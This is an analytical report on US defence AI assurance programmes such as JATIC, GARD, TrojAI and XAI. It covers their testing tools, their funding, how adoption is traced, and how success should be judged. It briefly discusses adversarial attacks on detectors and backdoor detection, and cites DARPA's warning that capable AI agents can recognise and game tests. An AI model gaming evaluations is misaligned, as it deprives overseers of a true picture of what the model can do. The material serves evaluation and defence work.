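| Look for errors in the labels | RealLabel | The model finds 40 vehicles that have no label, and the engineer confirms and adds 30 |
| Score the model on ordinary images | MAITE metric | 0.50 |
| Imitate a different camera setting | NRTK | 0.41 |
| Attack the images | HEART or Armory | 0.08 |
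| Repeat the attack with JPEG compression as a defence | Armory | 0.30 |
| Map what the model relied on when it failed | XAITK | Some maps highlight the road instead of the vehicle |
| Produce a report | Gradient | A set of PowerPoint slides |

OpenTeams built checkmaite to bring JATIC's tools together in one application, so the engineer doesn't have to learn them all separately. People can use it through a graphical interface or from their own code. They bring their own models and datasets, and can save the results for later comparison. In its briefing, CDAO offers RAVEN to organisations that have no platform for running such tests. RAVEN is a package of open-source software that runs in the cloud or on local machines.

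The slides from this test would need careful reading. Compression seems to recover about half of the score lost to the attack, (0.30 − 0.08) / (0.50 − 0.08) = 0.52. But this figure may be far too high, because the engineer did not tailor the attack to the defence. Doing so takes expertise that JATIC's intended users lack. The last 10 or 20% of the solution, which CDAO did not expect such testers to reach, may well include the weakness that an enemy would look for.

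The drop from 0.50 to 0.41 is easier to act on. It suggests the model needs training images from more camera settings, and the engineer can repeat the same test after retraining. CDAO regards this as a main purpose of testing. It advises testers to use results to help decide which data to collect and label next, as well as whether to field a system. It also tells them to hold some data back, because they will "almost certainly" get the split between training and test data wrong at first.

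### Provided and funded

Turek said in March 2024 that DARPA had provided "some of those tools and capabilities" from GARD to CDAO, and other evidence supports this. Two Six had been developing Armory for JATIC since 2023, and CDAO's briefing lists both Armory and ART. But Turek claimed only that CDAO had received the tools. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that giving such products to CDAO "might enable broad transition" across the department.

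The evidence of funding is also good. Kitware published the value of both its awards, and Two Six credits both a US Army contract for JATIC and its earlier DARPA contract. HEART's page describes it as part of JATIC but does not give the amount IBM received.

The Pentagon's budget is less helpful because JATIC's share is hard to separate from the rest. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $582.6 million for a budget line called Alpha-1 Development Activities, about eleven times the $53.3 million for 2025. According to HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, which gives no figure for JATIC, the line covers testing tools, data labelling, trials of commercial generative AI, and cloud computing for US and allied forces. The year before, the equivalent testing work was in a different line, as part of a project called AI/ML Scaffolding (HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence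 Officer (CDAO)*).

A smaller budget line for responsible AI and AI assurance fell from $9.3 million in 2025 to zero in the 2026 request. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* explains that the Pentagon was consolidating the work elsewhere, so the drop is weak evidence of a cancellation. The larger line's growth is equally weak evidence that JATIC received more money.

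### Installed and used

It is harder to establish whether people installed the tools. CDAO's briefing invited anyone with an email address from the military, the government or certain government-sponsored research centres to join JATIC's server and download them, but this does not show how many people did so or ran the software afterwards. When Kitware described the second phase of its work, moving the tools into "more operational environments" was still an aim.

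Some people outside the development teams at least knew about the tools. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, a separate office that oversees weapons testing, pointed readers to Armory and ART on a page about GARD (DOT&E). MITRE offered students a project in which they would use JATIC's tools or evaluate how usable, relevant and consistent they were. Anyone who took up the project would probably have installed the tools, but that would not show that a military test centre used them.

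The strongest claim would be that a test with one of these tools affected a decision about a real system, such as a decision to delay a drone because HEART exposed a weakness in its object detector. CDAO certainly tested real systems. Its briefing draws lessons from supporting "various" AI programmes. According to its abstract, Elliot and Mehmood's *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program* (2024) covers lessons from "testing critical AI systems", including how to measure changes in data and how to test AI that must work with older equipment.

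Neither source identifies a system, though, or links a particular test to a JATIC tool. CDAO's staff could have learned these lessons with other software. Kitware and Two Six would have good reason to advertise a military user, but they don't name one in their announcements or documentation either.

A single test report could settle the matter if it stated the system, the tool and its version, the result, and what the programme's managers did about it. The military has good reason not to publish one, because a report on how to fool a drone's detector would help an enemy. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody has used the tools in this way, but it leaves outsiders with no basis for saying that somebody has.

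Independent scrutiny has also become harder. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the operational test office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The findings cover weapons testing in general, not JATIC, but the test office is one of the few bodies that could ask a military programme how it had tested its AI.

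### JATIC after the renaming

CDAO has changed its name and its place in the Pentagon. On 14 August 2025, the deputy secretary of defense put it under the department's head of research and engineering, with immediate effect (CDAO, 2025). The official reason, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), was to carry out a White House instruction to "drive AI adoption" in the department.

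JATIC continued after that move. In July 2026, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* still listed it first among the office's resources for testers, ahead of four written guides.

The Pentagon announced the new name on 13 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), existing programmes, calls to industry and partnerships were to continue without interruption. The announcement does not mention JATIC, though it names two large programmes: the Maven Smart System, which supports command and intelligence work, and the War Data Platform.

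The office then removed leaders' names from its website. In June, the leadership page had named the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform and several deputy chiefs. By late November it listed only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, the department's best-known AI system, or describe the office's current structure.

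JATIC probably still exists, since the Pentagon promised continuity and OpenTeams gives 2029 as the last year of funding. But the Pentagon's promise covers JATIC only by implication. Testers have to ask the office or its contractors whether anyone will still be maintaining armory-library or HEART next year.

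## How follow-on adoption is traced, and how reliable the traces are

A tester can ask the Pentagon's AI office whether HEART still has a maintainer. Finding out who has used HEART, or any other tool from these programmes, is harder because people can get free software without a purchase order and rarely report back. Auditors and researchers look for traces such as an agency's announcement, a contract, a copy of the code or a citation. Most of these can exist even if nobody has adopted the tool.

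### What the auditors found at DARPA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US government programmes for Congress. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers the 150 DARPA programmes that finished successfully between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, before any of the AI assurance programmes began. GAO defined transition as moving new technology from research to military users, including the programmes that buy equipment and the troops who use it.

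GAO concluded that DARPA had handed over some technologies successfully, but it could not reliably count them because DARPA had defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) adds that an agency with unreliable records of past handovers may plan new ones badly.

GAO examined a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors that had helped. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were generally visible when a programme started. The other two, which appeared later, were working closely with possible recipients and achieving clearly defined technical goals.

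Ten cases can suggest causes, but they are too few to estimate the missing success rate precisely. If five of the ten had transitioned, the share among all 150 could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The importance of demand also makes it harder to tell how much of a later result is due to the programme. If the military already wanted a technology, somebody else might have supplied it without DARPA.

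GAO found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to programme managers, who received little training in it. GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular reviews, expand the training and publish more technical data on finished programmes. The Pentagon replied in 2016 that DARPA's current reviews and training were enough, and refused to make DARPA use its "experimental" Open Catalog to publish the data. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

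### What has changed since

DARPA has since put more effort into handovers. It told prospective bidders about a new support team for programme managers and a Transition Council, which can approve more money for programmes that have achieved their technical aim (DARPA, 2024). The speaker, from the office that ran GARD, said it was to be expected that "only one or two programs" would complete a handover when managers had to arrange everything themselves. About a quarter of that office's staff leave every year, so before long few people there may remember who received a programme's software. The new arrangements may produce more handovers, but they don't record what recipients do afterwards.

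The Pentagon set up a Transition Tracking Action Group in February 2024 to work on its records across the department. The Department of Defense's *Transition Tracking Action Group (TTAG) Charter* states that its data systems "are unable to track outcomes for technology transition". The group's remedy is to add persistent identifiers to the main databases. If a research contract, a software release and a later weapons programme all carried the same identifier, an analyst could connect them without relying on anyone's memory. The charter does not name DARPA as a standing member, although it includes the office that oversees DARPA.

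The secretary of defense approved a plan to carry out this work, according to AFCEA's *Novel DoD Group Working on Cementing Its Place*. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) reports that the work was still in progress in August 2025. The gaps also extend to programmes still in development. The Pentagon's research office estimated that it knew about only 70% to 80% of what the armed services were developing in areas such as AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

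A transition rate means little without a definition of transition, and definitions vary. Until 2022, the department generally counted only technology that went into a programme to buy equipment. That year it widened the definition to include fielding a new capability, passing technology to industry or another government agency, and starting a follow-on programme to mature the technology. On a generous reading, CDAO's payments for further work on XAITK would count as a transition even if no tester ever ran the software. But for its own prototyping programmes, the research office counts a success only when a prototype moves into an established programme in one of the military departments, so the same handover could count under one definition but not the other.

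### Official statements, contracts and self-reports

An agency's statement is good evidence that a handover took place, since the agency was party to it, but weaker evidence of use. In 2013, GAO reviewed Pentagon programmes set up to help technology reach users and found that they reported an average transition rate of more than 70%. However, about a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for further development, and most of the programmes did not track projects after the handover. According to GAO, the Pentagon declined to require such tracking because it would take too much labour.

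Repetition can also make one statement look like several. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists ART among the things GARD's researchers "generated", although IBM had released it before the programme began. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, uses almost the same sentence on its own page, so a reader could mistake the two pages for independent evidence that GARD produced ART.

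Contract records are harder to inflate because they show who paid whom, when and how much, as with CDAO's awards to Kitware. But a laboratory that installs ART for free generates no contract, and a large contract may not list the open-source packages the supplier used. Budget lines are usually too broad to show spending on one tool, as with JATIC.

These records also contain little about failures. The Pentagon has tracked its small-business research awards through federal contract data and companies' own reports. Neither system was built to collect details about unsuccessful projects or equipment in the field, according to Defense One's *DOD falls short in measuring SBIR effectiveness, GAO says* (2014). The military departments supplemented this data with success stories gathered "on a somewhat ad hoc basis". The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not assess how much of the research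 had transitioned.

Self-reported databases can record outcomes that contracts miss, such as a new collaboration or a change in a hospital's practice. British research funders have used Researchfish, an online system in which grant holders list their publications, software, spin-out companies and influence on policy, both during the grant and for some years after it ends. Researchers decide which grants to credit, so a toolkit credited to three grants is counted three times when the grants' totals are added together. Grant holders may also not know about users who never contacted them, and they have little reason to look for evidence that nobody uses their work.

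Many people don't report, even when they have to. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*, from September 2026, found that American companies had submitted the required data on sales and investment for less than half of their earlier awards. Suppose companies report on 40 of 100 awards, and 20 of those 40 led to sales. The apparent success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be as low as 20%, if none of the unreported awards led to sales, or as high as 80%, if all of them did. More reports would narrow this range, but the reports themselves could still be wrong. The officials who run the American database told GAO they would not consider its data reliable without checks, for example against tax records.

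### Traces in code and papers

Public traces of software and datasets are easy to collect and don't depend on the funder's account. Tracing code ancestry means following copies of a program and the other software that depends on it. On GitHub, the main code-sharing website, users bookmark projects with stars and make copies called forks.

| Trace | What it detects | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low |
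|---|---|---|---|
| Code ancestry | Copies, and software built on the original | People fork code and never change it | Private copies are invisible, and so is an idea that someone rewrites from scratch |
| Package downloads | Installations from a public index | Automated systems install the same package repeatedly | A large organisation may download once and share its own copy |
| Repository stars | Interest from people with a GitHub account | A star takes one click and needs no installation | Many users never leave one |
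| Citations | Researchers who know of the work | Authors cite tools that they did not use | Companies and testers seldom publish papers |
| Dataset use in papers | Experiments run on the data | The programme's own teams may have written the papers | Authors may name the dataset vaguely or use it privately |

Code ancestry does not always reveal adoption. While Two Six kept JATIC's version of Armory on a closed server, an outsider following public forks would have missed the toolkit's most important descendant. A search for copied code also might not connect Vibecheck, the verification tool that Claude Code helped to write, with NNV, although both use star sets.

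Small download counts are easy to misread. The 377 weekly downloads recorded for xaitk-saliency may come from hundreds of users or only a few, because a developer's server may reinstall every package each time it tests a change. If that happens 20 times a day, one project produces 140 downloads a week, and three such projects would exceed xaitk-saliency's total.

The most useful step in tracing a dataset's adoption is to read the papers that cite it and exclude the programme's own, such as the 150 or so that TrojAI's teams produced. A list of people who requested the data is weaker evidence, as the small number of entrants in NIST's open media forensics contest suggests.

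### What ART's numbers can and cannot show

ART's adoption is hard to attribute to GARD because the tool is popular and predates the programme. Ecosyste.ms dates ART's GitHub repository to 15 March 2018, 21 months before GARD was due to start. The table combines the Ecosyste.ms count for March 2025 with figures from LF AI & Data for 2021, LF AI Foundation's *Trusted AI* for 2024 and beam's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* for 2026.

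| Date | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | More than 2,800 | 775 |
| June 2024 | About 4,500 | About 1,100 |
| March 2025 | 5,126 | 1,197 |
| May 2026 | About 6,000 | About 1,300 |

ART's star counts can be used to support opposite conclusions about GARD's effect. ART gained about 57 stars a month between December 2021 and June 2024, when GARD was running or winding down, and about 65 a month over the next 23 months. This could suggest that the programme made little difference, because interest grew slightly faster without it. But percentage growth slowed from about 21% a year to 16%, which could be attributed to losing DARPA's support. Neither interpretation accounts for the general rise of interest in AI security.

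Stars also accumulate, since few people remove them. ART had its highest star count in May 2026, when beam, which tracks activity on software projects, already classed it as "dying".

Counts of activity can also mislead. LF AI & Data reported 343 contributors to ART in 2021, while Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 131 people who wrote code changes, as of about 2025. The larger figure probably includes people who took part in other ways, such as reporting faults, and the lower one does not mean that ART lost contributors. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats*, 207 of the 372 proposed code changes came from bots, programs that do chores such as suggesting newer versions of other packages, so a project that looks busy may have few people working on it.

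Downloads would be better evidence that people install ART, but they can't isolate GARD's contribution because everyone installs the whole package. One download might come from a student trying an attack that IBM published in 2018, and another from a company testing an object detector with code from the GARD years. HEART also depends on ART, so one person installing HEART can add to the downloads of both.

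Citations have the same weakness. IBM's researchers published their paper on ART in 2018, and users of later versions often cite it. A citation from 2025 could therefore refer to work that DARPA paid for, work that it didn't, or just the toolbox in general.

The acknowledgement from IBM Research is a better starting point because it gives a DARPA contract number, HR001120C0013, which an investigator can use to look for the contractor, dates and amount in federal spending records. The investigator could then ask IBM which parts of ART its staff wrote under the contract. But IBM might have written some of those parts without DARPA, perhaps later or in a simpler form, since it was already developing the toolbox and had its own reasons to continue.

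The public counts can't show whether the military uses a tool. They leave out testers who use JATIC's own server, and a defence laboratory may copy ART once and install it on hundreds of isolated computers. So neither ART's popularity nor armory-library's low download count is evidence of whether the military uses that tool.

### Studies with a comparison group

The way to estimate what a programme added is to compare the people or projects it funded with similar ones it did not. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 young companies that received money in 2010 from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA. It compares them with rejected applicants, companies funded by another government programme, and other clean-technology start-ups.

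The funded companies clearly patented more than all three groups, and at about twice the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. They also did better than the rejected applicants on measures of business success such as raising venture capital, staying in business and being bought or listed on a stock exchange, but on these measures they did not differ significantly from other clean-technology start-ups. A comparison with only the rejected applicants would have suggested that ARPA-E's funding led to commercial success, when the agency may simply have picked stronger companies. With only 25 funded companies, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

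A stricter design compares applicants who scored just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by Howell, Rathje and colleagues, applies this design to the US Air Force's small-business awards. Companies that narrowly won "open" competitions, where they proposed their own ideas, later attracted more venture capital and more ordinary defence contracts than those that narrowly lost. Awards for technologies the Air Force had specified in advance had no such effect, although they made a company more likely to win another small-business award. The study is close to what AI assurance needs because its outcomes include later defence contracts, but those contracts don't show whether anyone used the technology.

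Repeating either study for AI assurance would require DARPA to release the names of rejected bidders or share them confidentially with researchers. The outcome measures would also have to change. Patents and venture capital are suitable measures for an energy start-up, but a university team may mainly produce a free toolkit or a computer science PhD graduate. Evaluators could instead record whether the team's software still worked after five years, whether outsiders had used it and where the team's students went.

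Sample size is a further obstacle. If half of the funded teams still had working software after five years, compared with a quarter of the rejected teams, a study would need about 55 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. XAI had eleven development teams, so evaluators would have to combine several programmes despite their differences in subject and design.

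Open-source software also complicates comparisons between funded and rejected teams, because a rejected team can download ART and Armory and do better work with them. The gap between the two groups would then shrink, and the programme would look less useful because its tools had spread. Evaluators could partly avoid this by comparing toolkits instead of teams. For example, they could compare ART with Foolbox, a library of attacks from the University of Tübingen, since both existed before GARD. If outside use of the two had grown at similar rates before the programme, a later difference between them would be some evidence of GARD's effect. With only two toolkits, however, IBM's marketing or one maintainer's change of job might equally explain the difference.

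*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2001), which DARPA funded, guards against selection bias more simply, by following the programmes that DARPA started in fiscal year 1991, about ten years earlier. Choosing programmes by start date keeps in the sample the failures that a collection of success stories would leave out. This method doesn't provide a comparison group, but DARPA could use it for its AI programmes without any rejected bidder's permission.

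### A protocol for a credible trace

A convincing trace doesn't need a large study, but some of it has to begin before the programme does. For a toolkit such as ART, it would have four parts:

1. Record a baseline. On the day the contract starts, the funder saves a copy of the software, lists what it can do and counts its known users. Developers then mark each later addition with the contract number, so that a user of an old attack does not count as a user of the programme's work.

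2. Name the users. The record gives the organisation, the version and the feature it used, and says whether the programme had ever paid that organisation. A military user might appear only in a restricted annex, which an auditor such as GAO could check.

3. Identify a decision that changed. For example, a test with a new attack might lead engineers to retrain an object detector or delay its use. The engineers should say what they had planned to do before they saw the result, and whether another available tool would have exposed the same weakness.

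4. Make a comparison. The evaluators choose similar toolkits or near-miss applicants at the start, before they know which will succeed, and collect the same information about them for at least five years after the money stops.

The third part is the most difficult to obtain for defence systems, but it needs only a few well-documented cases.

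## Whether lasting tools and trained people count as success

Judging whether a programme succeeded requires knowing what its funder promised and what else the money could have bought, as well as who used its toolkit.

### Promises and results

| Programme | Promised result | What it reached | Place of tools, data and people in the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Users who understand AI systems and trust them appropriately | Explanations helped on some difficult tasks; no general method | Toolkit planned from the start |
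| Assured Autonomy | Continual assurance of machines that learn | Tools that find failures and prove limited properties | Public tools planned from the start |
| GARD | A theory of deception and broad defences | Partial defences; little theory | Testbed was one of three objectives |
| TrojAI | A fast, accurate detector of backdoors | High scores in many test rounds; poor results on unfamiliar models | Data served the tests |
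| MediFor and SemaFor | Robust detection of fake media | Detectors that weaken on newer or processed fakes | Handover planned; SemaFor's public catalogue announced in its final phase |
| Confiance.ai | A platform of tools for trustworthy AI | An engineering method and a catalogue of tools | Tools were the goal |
| TAS | Autonomous systems that people can and do trust | No agreed way to tell | Skills programme from the start |

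Confiance.ai came closest to delivering its main goal, a set of tools. Assured Autonomy can also fairly count its tools as success, because the programme's technology was meant to take the form of public tools for commercial and defence use, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)*.

XAI also promised a toolkit, but *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the programme's aim as revolutionary approaches rather than incremental improvements to existing techniques. A well-maintained package for drawing saliency maps is useful, but it doesn't meet that aim.

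GARD is a mixed case. DARPA planned the testbed from the start but gave priority to improving robustness. By 2024, the handover of tools had become one of the main achievements it reported.

SemaFor's catalogue is the clearest example of an output that became prominent late in a programme. Because of that timing, the catalogue isn't evidence that SemaFor met its original goal. The timing doesn't prove that DARPA was covering for a missed goal either, since a programme has more software to publish in its last year than in its first.

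### Why a missed goal can be acceptable

An agency that funds only research likely to work is probably avoiding the hardest problems. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that a few innovations produce most of the benefits, so one success can justify many failures.

Suppose a programme costs $50 million and has a 5% chance of producing something worth $2 billion. On average it returns $100 million (0.05 × $2 billion), so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. If the agency runs 20 such programmes, there is still a 36% chance that all of them fail (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

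With no other benefits, the programme needs at least a 2.5% chance of success to cover its cost. If it reliably leaves tools and trained people worth $20 million, it needs only 1.5%. These lasting outputs can therefore justify funding a programme that is unlikely to succeed, but they don't make it a success if it fails to meet its goal.

One weakness of this argument is that an agency that chose hopeless topics could also use it to excuse a long run of failures. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the success rate of one-in-a-thousand ideas soon enough to help politicians decide whether to keep funding them. There are certainly too few AI assurance programmes to measure such a rate.

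A better argument for counting shared tests as a success doesn't depend on a rare breakthrough. If a set of test models costs $3 million to build and would save each of ten companies $500,000, together they would save $5 million, but no company would pay for the set alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A government can solve this problem by funding the set and giving it away. The problem can arise even among companies that don't compete, as long as they can't charge one another for most of the benefit.

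However, companies supply some shared tools, as IBM did with ART. So the argument is strongest for things that are expensive to build and hard to sell, such as TrojAI's thousands of trained models.

Failures can also be informative. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what one of XAI's research teams learned. Many agents that had learned to perform well were extremely brittle, and explaining their behaviour didn't work. People also formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked, and often kept them. Anyone building an explanation tool now has reason to check first that the agent behaves consistently enough to explain, and then to test what users believe about it.

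Some of these lessons appear in DARPA's *AI Forge*, the research agenda for a programme announced in June 2026. *AI Forge* warns that automated explanations may be fluent but false, and could lead people to trust a system too much. It also says that probably nobody can guarantee clean data for models trained on much of the internet, and calls for ways to limit the damage from backdoors, whereas TrojAI's approach was to inspect the finished model. But the agenda doesn't attribute these changes to XAI or TrojAI, and other researchers had raised the same problems, so it is hard to tell how much the two programmes redirected the field.

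### Networks that outlast the contract

The best-developed argument for counting people as a result comes from research on computer chips. In *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development*, Fuchs (2010) studied DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office between 1992 and 2008. From about 50 interviews with programme managers, academics and people in industry, Fuchs concluded that much of DARPA's influence came from changing who worked with whom.

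One example concerns silicon-germanium, a material that can make chips faster. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a DARPA manager a graph with two data points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. The manager sent a small amount of money, then found that an IBM researcher had been working on the same idea and funded that work too. The manager also funded a start-up founder.

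DARPA also required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another. The start-up's founder and the IBM researcher had never published or patented anything together, and might otherwise have kept their results within their own organisations. Others took DARPA's funding as a sign that the idea was worth backing. IBM began investing its own money, and a professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, often followed DARPA.

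This mechanism could apply to AI assurance. Members of XAI's psychology team kept working together, and several MediFor teams later entered the Digital Safety Research Institute's contests. XAI may also have helped to name its field. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation to 2004, but cites an earlier survey that credits DARPA with making it popular. A shared name helps researchers find one another, though it can also attract people who only relabel their existing work.

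Fuchs' study offers only limited evidence in defence of failed programmes. It covers four technologies in one office. Two had reached mainstream chip production, and industry considered the other two important for the future. IBM took over funding silicon-germanium because it saw value in the results. The study therefore shows how a network can help a promising technology spread, but not what a network is worth if the technology doesn't work. Fuchs calls for research on how managers deal with technologies that nobody takes up.

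Opinions differed even in the chip industry. Someone at an established computer company told Fuchs that most of the DARPA-funded work in its laboratories had never produced anything of commercial value, though it might have been useful to the wider industry.

### The objections, and how well they hold up

Critics can object that a funder who counts whatever is left at the end can never fail, because a programme whose detector doesn't work can still be credited with building a community. The best reply is that research produces useful things nobody planned, and these shouldn't be ignored just because the call for proposals didn't mention them. That is a good reason to count an unplanned toolkit as a benefit, but not to say that the programme met its goal. The objection therefore holds against SemaFor's catalogue, and against any claim that ART's popularity makes up for GARD's missing theory.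 It has little force against Confiance.ai or Assured Autonomy, whose funders asked for tools at the start.

A second problem is that the people who run these programmes also write most of their histories. XAI's managers helped to write its retrospective, and people in the programme wrote TrojAI's final report. They also have their careers to consider. Azoulay and colleagues note that a period as a DARPA manager can lead to a senior job in science or government. Outsiders have had little chance to check these accounts. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics who had been allowed into DARPA's internal archives.

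In the managers' defence, both accounts are frank about failures, and independent teams tested much of the technology. NIST scored TrojAI's detectors itself, so it did not have to rely on the teams' own claims about how well they worked. But NIST did not assess whether TrojAI was worth its cost or whether a different programme would have done better, so the objection still applies to those questions almost in full.

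Software decay is a more practical worry. ART's security flaws show that even a popular toolkit can fall behind. A defender of DARPA could answer that upkeep isn't the agency's job. Fuchs found that programme managers deliberately avoided becoming the "sustaining piece" for a technology, with good reason, since companies can come to depend on government money.

But this reply conflicts with the argument for funding shared tests. If companies won't pay enough to build such a test, they probably won't pay enough to maintain it either. IBM had a reason to keep paying for silicon-germanium because it could sell the chips, but nobody earns much from maintaining a free test of other people's AI models. The objection therefore holds for any toolkit without a funded maintainer. It is weaker for datasets and published methods, which need less upkeep. Trained people need jobs in which they can use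 what they learned.

Benchmarks raise a different problem because they encourage researchers to work on whatever is easy to score. Azoulay and colleagues say that DARPA's style of funding suits only goals that someone can quantify and track. An agency may then replace a vague but important aim, such as appropriate trust, with a number that is easier to collect. TrojAI's official language-model test, for example, left out the weaker backdoors that some detectors struggled to find. DARPA's agenda for AI Forge says that today's fixed benchmarks don't credibly predict how AI agents perform in the real world, and that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and game it.

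Programmes still need scores, as XAI showed when it ended with no way to rank its teams' methods. A well-chosen number can even become a lasting output. In 2010, the US energy research agency ARPA-E required applicants to one programme to project storage costs of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, that figure became the industry's usual benchmark. It worked because battery buyers care about cost. A score on artificial backdoors matters only if it predicts performance on real ones, so this objection still applies wherever nobody has checked whether it does.

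The last objection is that the money had other uses. By Gunning's figures, XAI's eleven development teams would have cost at least $35 million. That would pay one software engineer, at $250,000 a year, to maintain a toolkit for 140 years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the engineer would need methods to put in the toolkit and XAI's teams also studied thousands of users. But it shows that the surviving software alone can't justify the cost.

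Other ways of funding research might also train people better. Azoulay and colleagues cite a study of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which let them choose and change their own direction. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. But another study they cite found that ARPA-E's awards led to more patents than similar awards from elsewhere in the US Department of Energy, with at least as many publications. Neither study covers AI or measures toolkits. The objection remains unanswered because none of the programmes in the table has published a comparison with another way of spending its budget.

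### Two invented programmes

Harbour and Lantern are imaginary programmes that each cost $40 million. Both leave behind the same toolkit, the same 2,000 test models and 20 people with doctorates.

| | Harbour | Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A detector that catches 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models | The toolkit, the test models and the doctorates |
| Result | The best detector catches 60% | Everything delivered |
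| Users five years later | Only teams that Harbour had paid | Two government laboratories and a car maker, none of them paid by Lantern |
| Decisions changed | None known | One laboratory rejected a model after testing it |

Lantern looks like the success here. It kept its promise, and outsiders used the results to make a decision. Harbour did neither.

Now suppose the two programmes swap users. Harbour has still missed its goal, but the laboratories and the car maker are getting real value from its work. Lantern has still done what it promised, but hardly anyone benefits. A minister asking whether the funder kept its word should prefer Lantern, while one asking whether the public gained anything should prefer Harbour. The first question depends on what was promised and the second mostly on who uses the work, so a single verdict of "success" hides a disagreement about which question matters.

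The promise also affects what each programme should be compared with. Suppose a contractor could have built the toolkit and test models for $8 million, and 20 doctorates would have cost $6 million, at $300,000 each. The same outputs would then have cost $14 million. Harbour can say that the other $26 million paid for a serious attempt at a detector, which might have worked. Lantern didn't promise such an attempt, so it has to explain why it paid nearly three times as much as the outputs would have cost elsewhere.

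Funders have a reason to be careful about promising tools. Such a promise makes a programme easier to complete, but if the programme fails, no one can excuse the failure by saying the research was risky.

### AI Forge and its university forum

In 2026, DARPA included shared outputs in the goals of two new programmes. AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the NSF, covers making AI systems understandable, keeping them under human control and protecting them from attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is also closely involved.

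DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), says the programme will set up a forum of universities, AI companies and government agencies to choose and manage university research. DARPA hopes to build a "durable research ecosystem" in which people and ideas move more freely between the three groups. The research agenda says success will depend on both new techniques and a lasting partnership whose members share tools, standards and benchmarks.

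DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities, describes projects lasting up to a year, with awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more. It requires participants in the forum to share what the projects produce, preferably under a liberal open-source licence. DARPA told universities that couldn't accept this condition not to respond.

Sharing within a forum gives fewer people access than public release does, but the forum's later rules call for wider sharing. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the application site, tells teams to use permissive open-source licences and recommends Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software. Teams may propose an equivalent licence, subject to government approval.

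The forum also involves possible users early. GovSignals lists the Pentagon's AI office, IARPA, US Cyber Command and several branches of the military as government sponsors. As with Confiance.ai, this should make it easier to move tools into use, but a sponsor's use of a tool will be weaker evidence of its merits than an outsider's.

It is less clear how AI Forge will train people. Its budgets can cover student stipends and tuition, but a doctorate takes several years and an award lasts 12 months. A student would need a series of awards, or other funding, to finish a thesis on the subject. New calls are due about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the list of research challenges as often, so the next award may be for a different problem.

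DARPA also doesn't define a "durable" partnership by any number or date. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA describes the response from universities as validation of an urgent national demand, but a simpler explanation is that universities want to hear about research funding. The number of members is little help in predicting whether the forum will produce anything or last once the awards stop.

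### CLARA and its shared library

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is easier to judge because DARPA has given its shared software its own team and test. DARPA's *CLARA* describes an attempt to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step. For example, a neural network might identify a vehicle while a set of rules determines whether the military may attack it. The reasoning is meant to be built into the learning system, including its training, rather than added afterwards as a check.

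DARPA (2026) planned to start the work on 22 June 2026 and run it for two years, with up to $2 million for each research team. According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), software and algorithms developed in the programme "should be open sourced". DARPA also very strongly prefers open data, because the teams will have to show their results to one another.

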